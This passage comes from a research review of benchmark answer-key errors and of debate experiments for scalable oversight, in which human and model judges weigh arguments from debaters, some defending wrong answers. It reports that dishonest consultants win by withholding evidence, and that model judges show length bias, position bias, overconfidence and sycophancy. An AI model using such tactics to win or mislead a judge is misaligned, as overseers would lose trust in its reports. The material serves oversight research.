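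### What experts found in MMLU

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts examine 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts first decided whether each question and its options were clear. If both were clear, they checked whether the question had no correct answer, several correct answers or a wrong answer key.

Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of its 100 questions. About 33 had a wrong answer key, 14 were unclear and 4 had more than one correct answer. The experts checked clarity first and would have counted a question that was both unclear and wrongly keyed as unclear, so the true number of wrong keys may be higher.

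The types of error varied by subject. Formal logic had many wrong answer keys, while the main problem in machine learning was unclear questions and options. But "unclear" covers much more than ambiguous words. One econometrics question, for example, refers to "equation 16" without printing it. Most unclear options came from errors in copying the original source, such as splitting one option in two. The category closest to the ship item may be "multiple correct answers", which includes distractors synonymous with the key.

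Gema and colleagues consider missing context especially hard to catch. The professional law questions are based on US law but do not state this, and a distractor that is wrong in the United States could be right elsewhere. This is a scope problem, since the answer depends on which country's law the stem covers. An American expert could easily overlook it, just as a question-writer overlooks a second meaning.

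Errors in the key can also change how models compare. On virology, Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th when every question counted and tied for first when only the sound ones did. Only three points separated first place from 16th in the original scores, so small changes could reorder the models. In professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones when scored against the original key. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorized those questions.

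### What experts found in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by specialists. Scale Labs, part of one of the organizations behind it, reports that 24 percent are multiple choice, so most of the exam's errors don't involve distractors. The errors still show how often experts write an unclear question compared with a wrong answer.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, re-checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts reviewed the question, the answer and the explanation, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, sometimes changing only the explanation, and marked 689 as uncertain.

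Among the questions that they did not approve unchanged, wrong answers were much more common than faulty questions in the subjects where experts could usually reach a verdict:

| Sample | Wrong key or answer | Unclear or faulty question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU virology, 100 random questions | 33% | 14% |
| HLE mathematics, questions not approved unchanged | 36.8% | Under 8%, including uncertain cases |
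| HLE biology and medicine, questions not approved unchanged | 38.2% | Under 8%, including uncertain cases |

The HLE percentages exclude questions that passed, so they would be lower as a share of all questions. Even the small group of faulty questions contains few clear cases of ambiguous wording. Among the corrected computer science questions, 95 percent of the faults in the question were errors of notation, formatting or terminology. Physics was the only one of the five corrected subjects where ambiguous, contradictory or underspecified questions were the most common fault, at 57 percent, and it had few faults in total.

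The corrections raised models' scores by between 30 and 40 percentage points on questions where the experts had changed the question or the answer. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14 to 52 percent on these questions, and from 33 to 43 percent on the whole text-only test. Some of this gain may be circular, because the reviewers used models to find suspicious answers and propose corrections, although experts had the final say.

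Ambiguous questions may be more common than the table suggests, because experts would find them the hardest to classify. Zhai and colleagues marked a question as uncertain if, for example, experts could not resolve a disagreement or the answer required unusual assumptions. In physics, engineering and the humanities, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the questions that were not approved as written had uncertain wording, an uncertain answer or both.

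Models' stated confidence might help experts decide which of these to examine first. After experts repaired the faulty questions, the models' average confidence in their answers to those questions rose by about 2 to 11 points, but it barely changed across the whole test. However, a model can also report low confidence on a clear question because it is hard, or high confidence on an ambiguous one if it detects only one of the meanings.

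## Experiments in which debaters defend the best distractor

An audit can show that a distractor is defensible, but not how often someone defending it would persuade a judge. Several experiments between 2022 and 2024 came closer to measuring this. Researchers took questions from QuALITY, had people or models argue for the key and for a tempting wrong answer, and recorded which answer the judge chose. They usually removed questions that careful readers had found ambiguous, so the results mostly concern hard questions with clear answers.

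### Ninety seconds with the story

In April 2022, Parrish and colleagues published the experiment that included the two arguments about Si Pond's humility. They paid 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for one of two options in at most 500 characters, with one to three snippets from the text. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a key they had defended, but 50 cents for a distractor, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

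The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked, and then had 90 seconds with the whole story. In one condition they saw nothing else, in another they also saw the snippets, and in a third they saw the snippets and the arguments. Clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the story.

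Snippets helped, but arguments did not. Parrish and colleagues also broke down the results by how the wrong option had qualified. Some qualified because hurried readers had often chosen them, some because careful readers had named them the best distractor, and about half for both reasons.

| Why the wrong option qualified | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
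| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Judges did worst on the options that only careful readers had singled out. Wording-based distractors may be most common in this group, because a careful reader can see the case for an option like "It was invisible", which a hurried reader may miss. Adding arguments to the snippets also lowered accuracy most in this group, by 4.6 points, compared with 2.8 and 1.6 points in the others. This is consistent with the writers making good use of loose readings.

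However, differences of two or three points between the groups could easily be due to chance. The group was also harder for judges who saw no arguments, and by a wider margin. Parrish and colleagues therefore doubted that the writers had found better arguments for these options, but had no convincing explanation for the gap.

The arguments may have failed to help because the writers worked independently and did not respond to each other. A judge could read that Si wanted little money and that he was unaware of his fame without getting any help in deciding what "humbleness" meant. Judges were slightly more likely to choose an option with a longer argument, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Judges who ignore the arguments avoid false claims but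 also miss any useful corrections.

The writers produced arguments for an average of 14.2 questions per story. Parrish and colleagues then removed questions that QuALITY's records showed were ambiguous, which left an average of 13.3 in the published dataset. This was sensible for their purposes, but the missing 6 percent would be the most useful questions for studying wording.

### Counter-arguments and the option to abstain

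In October 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues followed up with *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, for which they hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments. They kept the 16 most accurate of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. The judges answered once after the original arguments and again after the rebuttals. For comparison, they also judged questions with only the story and snippets.

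One question, which the researchers picked at random as an example, was "What is the main concern of the alien ship?" In both options, the ship wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed, either to its masters (the key) or to bounty hunters who were after them (the distractor). The writer defending the distractor argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters, since they wanted their captives in good condition. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and it included the ship's statement that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

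An advocate could stretch "bounty hunter" to cover anyone who hunts people down, but the term normally implies a reward, and the argument included no evidence of one. A rebuttal could weaken this distractor by supplying facts. That would be harder with "invisible", because the judge might know all the facts and still be unsure what the word means.

Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. Under the original payment scheme, abstaining was the best choice for a judge who was less than 60 percent sure. A later version raised this threshold to 75 percent. These were the final judgments:

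| Threshold and materials | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when judges answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, snippets only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60%, snippets and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75%, snippets only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75%, snippets and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Neither the arguments nor the counter-arguments had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. At the 60 percent threshold, for example, judges who saw arguments were right 72.8 percent of the time before the counter-arguments and 72.2 percent afterwards.

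In principle, letting judges abstain helps with ambiguous questions, because a judge who thinks both answers are defensible doesn't have to guess. But a judge may also abstain after failing to find the right paragraph, so the abstention rate doesn't measure ambiguity. Some judges avoided abstaining because they didn't like to seem indecisive.

Parrish and colleagues then read four randomly chosen stories and all the arguments about them. They noticed that some questions had one true answer and one false one, while others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of the story. On the interpretive questions, both answers could be correct, though one was better or more complete, and the two arguments seemed more evenly matched. They suspected that such questions made debate especially difficult in this setting, but did not test this by comparing judges' accuracy on the two kinds of question.

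### Do two good arguments mean a bad question?

People with unlimited time answer about 90 percent of the hard QuALITY questions correctly (Michael and colleagues give a figure of 89 percent). Most of these questions therefore have an answer that people can find by reading the story carefully, and judges under time pressure are missing evidence that the story contains. This is one reply to the objection that a question is probably bad if people can write good arguments for two different answers, in which case a judge's failure to choose the key tells us little about debate.

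The careful readers' high average is good evidence against the claim that most of the questions are bad, but a minority could still be bad. If the readers were right 97.5 percent of the time on four-fifths of the questions and only 55 percent of the time on the rest, they would average 89 percent. Also, nobody tried to persuade them to accept a loose reading.

The researchers who read the four stories rated the original arguments for wrong answers 7.2 out of 10 on average, and those for right answers 7.5. They based these ratings on whether they could think of a better argument for the same side. A hopeless case could therefore score highly if the writer had argued it as well as possible, so the ratings do not show that the questions were bad.

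### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues, who collected their debates between February and August 2023, kept the story hidden from the judge. Their 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 of them belonged to New York University's debate team. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was:

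score = log₂(probability given to the key) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

A judge who stops immediately at 50 percent scores −1, one who gives the key 90 percent scores about −0.15, and one who gives it 10 percent scores about −3.3. On average, judges score best by reporting what they believe. A judge who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the question-writer preferred "hidden" to "invisible" should report 70 percent, so judges don't have to treat an ambiguous question as clear.

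Judges chose the correct answer in 84 percent of 154 human debates and 74 percent of 96 human consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead of humans, judges were correct in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies. Human consultants who defended the distractor won 40 percent of the time, but GPT-4 won only 13 percent. Models at the time were poor at defending wrong answers, and some gave away the right answer when the judge asked about the other option.

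Three changes could explain why debate helped here but not in the earlier experiments: the judges depended entirely on the debaters, could ask them questions, and could keep the debate going until they were satisfied. Michael and colleagues suggest all three, but their experiment cannot show which ones mattered.

They also used the debaters' ratings of each key to estimate how well a perfect judge could have done. Debaters rated 10 percent of the keys as evenly disputable and another 3 percent as probably or definitely wrong. If a perfect judge matched half of the disputable keys and none of the wrong ones, its accuracy would be about 92.5 percent. Doubtful keys could therefore account for 7.5 of the 16 percentage points by which judges fell short of perfect accuracy.

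This estimate may be too pessimistic. A judge can sometimes guess which answer the question-writer intended even when that answer is wrong, as in the "Rx" debate about the two services of doctors. A debater who has spent several rounds defending the distractor may also be more inclined to call the key disputable.

### Errors that involve the question

Michael and colleagues read every session in which the judge chose the wrong answer and tagged the likely causes. Their percentages are consistent with 24 such debates and 25 such consultancies. In 46 percent of these debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. In 38 percent, the judge had overlooked a clear argument, and in 25 percent, the judge had stopped after a single round. The main problem in the consultancies was that the judge could not get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened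 in 52 percent of them.

Three of the tags could involve ambiguous wording:

| Tag | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge misread or misinterpreted the question | 17% (about 4) | 4% (about 1) |
| Bad question | 13% (about 3) | 4% (about 1) |
| Focuses on semantics | 8% (about 2) | 0% |

A session could have more than one tag, so between four and nine wrong debates, or 3 to 6 percent of all the human debates, had at least one of these tags. Only two debates, or about 1 percent, had the tag for questions that depend on slight differences in meaning.

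These numbers are small, but they come from questions on which every careful reader had chosen the key. The debates excluded questions without unanimous agreement, where wording problems are more likely. The tags also leave out debates in which the debaters disputed the wording but the judge still chose the key. Michael and colleagues asked participants to rate each debater's focus on facts or semantics from 1 to 5. Comparing those ratings between right and wrong verdicts would be a more direct test.

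The three tags were more common in debates than in consultancies. This could be chance, or debate could be better at correcting factual mistakes than at resolving disagreements about meaning. If so, as debaters got better at finding evidence, wording would cause a growing share of the remaining errors, even if the number of wording errors stayed the same.

### How wording disputes play out

The transcripts show that facts can sometimes settle an apparent dispute over wording. In "The Cool War", a Russian spy called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents, and the question is "Why did Pashkov sell small arms to the Cubans?" The keyed answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, and the distractor is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. He could have wanted both, since he tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United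 States."

Michael and colleagues publish this question in all four settings. In the human debate, the honest debater showed that Pashkov took an invoice from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car. The police could then trace the car to the Cubans, who are arrested in the story. The judge chose the key with 99 percent confidence. In the human consultancy, the consultant defended the distractor, kept returning to the line about a disturbance, and never mentioned the car. The judge chose the distractor with 60 percent confidence.

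The invoice shows what Pashkov actually used the Cubans for and makes his remark to them look like sales talk, though it does not prove that he had no interest in troubling the Americans. When GPT-4 argued both sides, both debaters quoted the remark but interpreted it differently. The judge complained that the debate had become circular and chose the key with only 65 percent confidence.

In another consultancy, the consultant's argument depended on the meaning of "primary". The story, "Muck Man", is about people called changelings, whose bodies doctors have altered to suit other planets. The question was what "seems to be the primary benefit" of becoming one. The answer marked correct is efficient labor and reduced prison sentences, and the distractor is superhuman powers. The consultant defended the distractor, arguing that the powers came first because changelings needed them before they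 could do the work. The consultant also pointed out that the main character wanted powers to take revenge on a company.

In this argument, "primary" means "first in a chain of causes" instead of "most important", and the question is about one man instead of changelings in general. The judge noticed the narrower question, remarked that the discussion was "devolving into semantics", and chose the key with 90 percent confidence. By then the consultant had made nine speeches, and the judge, after repeatedly asking for missing lines, had learned that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling and that the law offered convicts shorter sentences if they became one. Without those facts, the loose reading might have been more convincing.

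Michael and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate particular points, but they also publish five randomly chosen human debates. One is about the title of the story "Jupiter's Joke". In the distractor, the joke is a trick that scorpion-like aliens are playing on a man called Casey. In the key, it is the irony that a court has sent Casey to face creatures that are less dangerous than people thought. The two options use "joke" in different senses, but the judge chose the distractor with 90 percent confidence, mainly because the honest debater had twice misreported the story. The honest debater had admitted one of these mistakes, about where some emeralds were hidden, and blamed careless reading. The debater for the distractor had no direct evidence that the aliens were planning the trick.

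In another of the random debates, the question was which feeling two characters, McCray and Hatcher, both have "at least once". The key was alarm and the distractor was excitement. One instance for each character would satisfy "at least once", and the debater for the distractor quoted a description of Hatcher as "more than a little excited" and a passage in which McCray grins. "Excited" can also mean agitated as well as eager, which makes the distractor even easier to defend. The judge ended the debate after one round and chose alarm with 99 percent confidence, reasoning that McCray was unlikely to be excited because he was a prisoner. The answer matched the key, but the judge never addressed the evidence for the distractor.

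Whether a judge chose the right answer is a poor guide to how the judge handled ambiguous wording. A judge can misinterpret the wording and still choose the correct answer, or choose the distractor after losing patience with the honest debater for an unrelated reason.

### Debates between models

Khan and colleagues had models do all the arguing. Their main experiment with human judges began in December 2023, and 21 judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. A copy wrote 16 versions of each speech, and another model picked the one it rated most persuasive.

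| Judge | Question and options only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model that could read the whole story scored 92.5 percent. The models are several generations old, but later work with human judges, such as *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), has also found an advantage for debate over consultancy.

Letting human judges question the debaters did not improve the judges' accuracy. This is a little surprising, since judges could ask what an unclear option meant, but they may have had little need to because every careful reader had found the questions clear.

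Khan and colleagues also held a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four models with different ways of choosing or improving their speeches. They gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess, for defending keys and another for defending distractors. Under this system, the chance that the debater defending the key wins is:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The gap is one debater's rating for defending keys minus the opponent's rating for defending distractors. If the gap were 100 points, the debater with the key would win 64 percent of the time. Debaters generally had higher ratings when defending the key, and the difference was larger for more persuasive debaters. Judges were therefore more accurate when the debaters were more skilled. More skilled consultants made judges less accurate.

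This result is encouraging for debate, but the ratings average over many questions. The debater defending the correct answer could have a large advantage on most questions and a disadvantage on the few where the distractor is defensible if read loosely. Researchers would have to check whether the judge's accuracy on those few questions rose or fell as the debaters improved.

### Quotes help more than explanations

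In a separate test with a model judge, Khan and colleagues compared transcripts that contained only quotes, only arguments, or both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because a dishonest debater could invent events without having to support them. It was highest with quotes alone, and adding arguments to the quotes lowered it in both debate and consultancy.

The April 2022 experiment produced a similar pattern under very different conditions. Snippets helped human judges, but arguments added nothing. In a survey partway through Khan and colleagues' study, 81 percent of the human judges who responded said they mostly relied on quotes.

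One possible reason is that debaters need their own words to suggest a convenient reading of an option. A quote can show that the patrol saw nothing, but the debater has to argue that a thing nobody sees is invisible. The experiment did not test this explanation, and invented events may account for most of the effect. Removing the arguments would not fully solve the problem, because the judge would still have to interpret the options and might reach the loose reading unprompted.

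### Biases of the model judges

Khan and colleagues found four biases in their model judges:

- **Length.** They preferred longer arguments, even weaker ones.
- **Position.** They sometimes changed their verdict when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order.
- **Overconfidence.** They gave their chosen answers probabilities that were too high.
- **Sycophancy.** They sometimes believed quotes that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

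The researchers limited the number of words to control for length bias and ran each judgment in both orders to control for position bias. With only one order, a model that preferred option A could appear to favor a loose reading. Running both orders removes the average advantage of a position, but it does not help the judge determine which reading is right.

Overconfidence makes it harder to use a judge's doubts to find ambiguous questions. The model's confidence was usually lower when swapping the answers changed its verdict, but it sometimes still exceeded 98 percent. Human judges in this experiment tended to be underconfident after debates. Keeping only the verdicts with at least 75 percent confidence left 65 percent of the questions and raised accuracy to 94 percent. Confident judges in Michael and colleagues' study were less reliable. They were right in only 88 percent of the human debates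 where they reported at least 95 percent confidence.

### Why 161 people chose the wrong answer

Human judges in Khan and colleagues' main experiment made 161 wrong judgments, in 12 percent of debates and 22 percent of consultancies. The researchers read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, and recorded what contributed to each mistake. The percentages in the table overlap because a mistake could have several causes. The table leaves out three causes, such as accidentally selecting the wrong answer, that each contributed to no more than 5 percent of the mistakes in either procedure.

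| Contributing cause | Wrong consultancies | Wrong debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from the consultant | 74% | Not applicable |
| Judge believed the consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | Not applicable |
| Side with the key chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% |
| Side with the key did not answer the opponent | Not applicable | 26% |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotes | 5% | 26% |
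| Judge misread the debate or missed evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Correct answer was only implicit | 4% | 14% |
| Debate was confusing | 1% | 9% |
| Judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 3% | 5% |
| Judge made an invalid leap of logic | 4% | 2% |

None of the error categories covers ambiguous wording, so better debaters might correct most of the errors on these 47 questions by choosing better quotes. But the lack of such a category is weak evidence about ambiguous questions, because the researchers had tried hard to exclude them.

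Besides the unanimous answers and clarity ratings described earlier, they required the question-writer to have marked the same answer, and they checked each question and its two remaining options by hand. Questions with an obvious loose reading would rarely pass all these checks. Michael and colleagues required unanimous answers but not unanimous clarity ratings, and they found some errors that involved semantics or bad questions. Their looser filter may explain why they found such errors, though they also used different debaters and a different list of causes.

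The sample is also small. If 2 percent of the questions that passed the filter still had a serious wording problem, a random set of 47 would contain none of them 39 percent of the time (0.98⁴⁷).

The categories could also hide an ambiguous question, because none of them covered a judge who had a reasonable case for the chosen answer. Suppose a judge understood the whole ship story and chose "It was invisible" on the loose reading. Someone who treated the answer key as correct might attribute this to a mistaken intuition or an invalid leap of logic, or might blame the honest debater for not answering the opponent.

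An "implicit" correct answer requires large inferences or guesses beyond the text. The error rates imply about 57 wrong debates, so this cause contributed to about eight of them. Some could resemble the interpretive questions that Parrish and colleagues found difficult, where one answer is better but the other isn't plainly false. But an implicit answer can still be the only sensible one, so the eight errors are not necessarily all problems of wording.

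Pooled verdicts provide better evidence that wording problems were rare in this sample. When Khan and colleagues combined the verdicts of up to six people on each question, giving more weight to confident verdicts, accuracy in debates rose from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent, leaving only one or two of the 47 questions wrong. If the debates had persuaded most judges to accept a loose reading on many questions, pooling would have preserved those mistakes.

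### Choosing distractors that models will defend

Khan and colleagues used the best distractor because their models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, probably as a result of training that encouraged honesty. If one side concedes, the judge looks very accurate without having learned to tell a good argument from a bad one. The problem was worse on datasets such as MMLU, where the models struggled to argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

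The best distractors in QuALITY were easier to defend, because a long story usually contains quotes that seem to support them. Khan and colleagues explain that a story can be "ambiguous enough" that models tend not to refuse to argue for the wrong side. They mean that evidence in the story can seem to support both sides, not that an option has two meanings. But either kind of ambiguity might help a model find something it can honestly defend.

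The experiment therefore used the wrong answers that were easiest to defend, but only from questions that every careful reader had called clear. Many of the remaining distractors probably depend on missing context, like the one about the Senator who supposedly chewed out Conners. Such distractors suit a test of whether debaters can bring out hidden evidence, but they make 88 percent a doubtful guide to how judges would do on questions whose wording allows a loose reading.

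### Debaters trained by self-play

Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to win debates through self-play, in which copies of a model debate each other and the model learns to produce speeches that are more likely to persuade the judge. A model judge answered QuALITY questions more accurately when the debaters had been trained this way. Training consultants to be persuasive did not improve the judge's accuracy. The result for debaters agrees with that of Khan and colleagues, although their debaters became more persuasive by selecting or revising drafts, not through training.

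The effect of more practice is harder to predict for ambiguous questions. In the sample debate described earlier, about what a man wanted to ask his girlfriend, practice might help one debater explain why the natural reading is better, or help the other make the less natural reading sound profound.

Since the reward was the judge's confidence, training would encourage whichever of these raised it. The average improvement shows that winning and being right tended to coincide across the whole question set, but not that they did so on questions like this one. To test that, researchers could set aside questions with a known loose reading, have people write a clearer version of each, and compare the judge's accuracy on both versions before and after the debaters' training.

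## Experiments that test model judges and compare them with people

Researchers could test whether model judges fail on the same wording as people by giving both groups the ship item, then a version with "invisible" reworded, and comparing how much each group improves. No debate experiment seems to have done this. Some studies come close by using questions that people interpret differently, or by examining cases where a model and a person graded the same answer differently. In the other studies, ambiguous wording is only one of several possible causes of a judge's mistakes.

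### Debate when the judge has all the information

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested four model judges on questions from nine datasets. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than answering alone. On text-only tasks where everyone had the same information, GPT-3.5 did better after a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also the debater, did worse.

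If debate helps mainly by supplying missing facts, it should help less with a word like "invisible", but this experiment did not test that. Kenton and colleagues generally paired the key with a randomly chosen wrong answer, so if one of an item's three distractors relied on wording, it would have appeared only a third of the time. They also used no human judges.

### People and models before and after a debate

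Carro and colleagues tested both model and human judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten subjects such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per speech. Human judges first said which of two general claims about the subject they believed, and about half chose the false one. The judges then picked one of the two specific statements, read the debate and picked again.

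The study had 507 human judges in five conditions, but its main result comes from 92 people who each judged one debate alone. The models in the table judged without instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| All 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| 45 people with a false general belief | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| 47 people with a true general belief | 61.7% | 70.2% |
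| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The overall gain for people was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four did the reverse. Among the models in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's large drop were significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not quite significant (p = 0.068).

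People improved more than the models, but they also had more to learn. Even after the debate, they were less accurate than GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4 had been before it. The models probably knew many of the facts from training.

Consultancy did not help the 80 human judges. Their accuracy slipped from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. A consultant who makes a loose reading sound natural could have the same effect, although these results do not show that wording was responsible.

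To make the models more like misinformed people, the researchers also told some of them to hold the false general belief. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4 to 20 percent but lowered that of GPT-5.2 from 17 to 6 percent. These figures are hard to compare with the human ones because the researchers told each model both to answer authentically from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. A model that kept its false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

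When the researchers grouped people's verdicts in threes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting models discuss their verdicts, however, could do harm. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time but a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. If most copies of a model accept a loose reading, discussion may therefore lead the rest to accept it too.

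### How the rule about a general stance affects the result

Carro and colleagues kept each debater to one general position to limit ambiguous language, but this rule probably also made some false statements much easier to refute.

In the pair about supersonic flight, for example, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which "significantly constrained the existing market". The false one is that the government supported exploratory research but later changed its priorities "after concluding that it was not viable". The false statement is close to something that happened, because the US government paid for much of the development of a supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, until Congress stopped the funding in 1971, partly because of doubts about its economics.

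A debater free to choose its own case could have described that program and explained that "not viable" meant "not commercially viable". Under the rule, it had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. In the published transcript, it says, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," which the opponent can refute just by mentioning Concorde.

The true statement also contains a loose phrase, "existing market". The opponent dates the ban to 1973 and Concorde's first commercial flights to 1976, so strictly speaking there was no existing market for the ban to constrain. The rule moved the debate from these questions of wording to a question of fact, where debate is most likely to work. The researchers ran no debates without the rule, so it is unknown how much of the 16-point gain depended on it.

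Other pairs can be read in more than one way. In one, the options are that the scientist Jacob Hanna "specializes in synthetic embryo models" or that his research "focuses on understanding genetic disorders" arising in early development. A scientist could do both, so a judge has to decide how much other work "focuses on" rules out.

Ambiguity may have affected who counted as misinformed. One general claim marked as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". Whether someone agrees may depend on whether they count a patch of printed tissue as an organ or are thinking of a transplantable heart. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no experts in these subjects checked the statements.

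### Judges that take sides

A judge could respond to an ambiguous question by saying that both answers are defensible. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested how often models do this. They collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. Five models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, handled the questions in four ways:

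- They answered the question themselves and could say that it was debatable.
- They compared two short arguments for opposite answers and could declare a tie.
- They scored each argument separately from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral.
- They judged a three-round debate and could declare a tie.

The models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions themselves, but on every dataset, all of them favored one side more often when they compared two arguments. A model that gives a neutral answer in conversation may therefore still pick a winner as a judge. The choice of debaters had little effect on how often a judge declared a tie.

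These judges could declare a tie, although in an early test GPT-4o rarely took a neutral position unless the prompt offered one. Most debate experiments instead make the judge choose one of two answers, so an ambiguous item can show up only as low confidence.

One group of 100 questions was about interpreting language. Each gives the beginning and end of a tiny story and asks which of two events better connects them. In one, a man buys a rooster, and it turns out that roosters crow whenever they feel like it. The choices are that the rooster never crowed and that the man built it a house in the backyard. A hundred people had answered each question, and at most 70 percent had agreed on an answer. These questions come closer to testing wording than anything in the debate experiments, but people disagree mainly about what makes a good explanation, not about two senses of a word.

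On these questions, the models were more neutral when scoring arguments separately than when answering. They may have recognized that both answers were defensible, but the judges also tended to reward clear reasoning and good presentation, so two well-written arguments could get the same score whichever answer the judge favored. GPT-4o also produced ties when scoring bare one-word answers, because it gave them all very low marks.

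For the moral, causal and language questions, Radharapu and colleagues compared the split in the models' verdicts with the split in people's answers. Judges with more consistent verdicts matched the human split less closely. Running a model judge several times is therefore a poor way to find ambiguous items, because the judge may choose "hidden" every time even if a third of careful readers would choose "invisible".

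However, a judge is sometimes right to prefer one defensible answer over another. In the ship item, "invisible" is defensible but "hidden" is better, so a judge that declared a tie would also be wrong.

### Forceful wrong answers

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested whether a forceful style could make a model judge choose a false answer. They used TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers often reflect common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the correct answer in neutral language, a second defended a wrong answer with emotion and complete certainty, and a third decided which was right. Neither side could reply. The five models were small (3 to 14 billion parameters), and the word limit ranged from 30 to 300.

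The override rate is the share of questions on which the judge chose the wrong answer. Agarwal and Khanna also calculated a version that gives confident verdicts more weight:

weighted override rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

They measured confidence by multiplying the judge's rating of its own certainty by a figure based on the probabilities it gave the two answers. For example, a rating of 4 out of 5 and a figure of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74.

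Suppose a judge gets three questions out of ten wrong, so its unweighted override rate is 30 percent. If its confidence is 0.8 when wrong and 0.4 when right, the confidence-weighted rate is 2.4/5.2, or 46 percent. If those confidence levels are reversed, the weighted rate is 18 percent. A judge that confidently accepted loose readings would therefore have a high weighted rate, but a judge that made factual errors with the same confidence would get the same score.

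For most models, the weighted rate was lowest when answers were capped at 90 to 120 words. Surprisingly, most judges also did worse on ordinary questions than on those designed to trick models.

Rates were high in a small group of questions about things that are easy to confuse. One question describes a historic Spanish football club with a "white-black kit" that helped to found La Liga and asks for the rest of its name, which begins with "Real". The correct answer is Real Union, and the wrong one is Real Madrid. Real Madrid was also a founding member and is much more famous, so the judge has to notice the kit. The difficulty comes more from salience than from a word with two senses.

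Agarwal and Khanna mention ambiguous wording as one possible reason for high rates in such groups. Their design cannot separate the effect of ambiguous wording from that of the advocate's style, because the advocate for the wrong answer always argued more forcefully. If both advocates used the same style, it would be easier to tell whether the wrong answer was tempting in itself.

### Looking for the point of disagreement

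Debaters have little reason to admit that they disagree only about a word. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced them with two advisers who try to find the right answer together. The procedure works as follows:

1. Two models answer a question independently. The researchers keep it if the answers differ and exactly one matches the key.
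2. Each adviser reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, which is the premise, step of reasoning or subquestion on which they differ.
3. Each adviser then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. The advisers stop when they agree, or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the discussion and chooses an answer.

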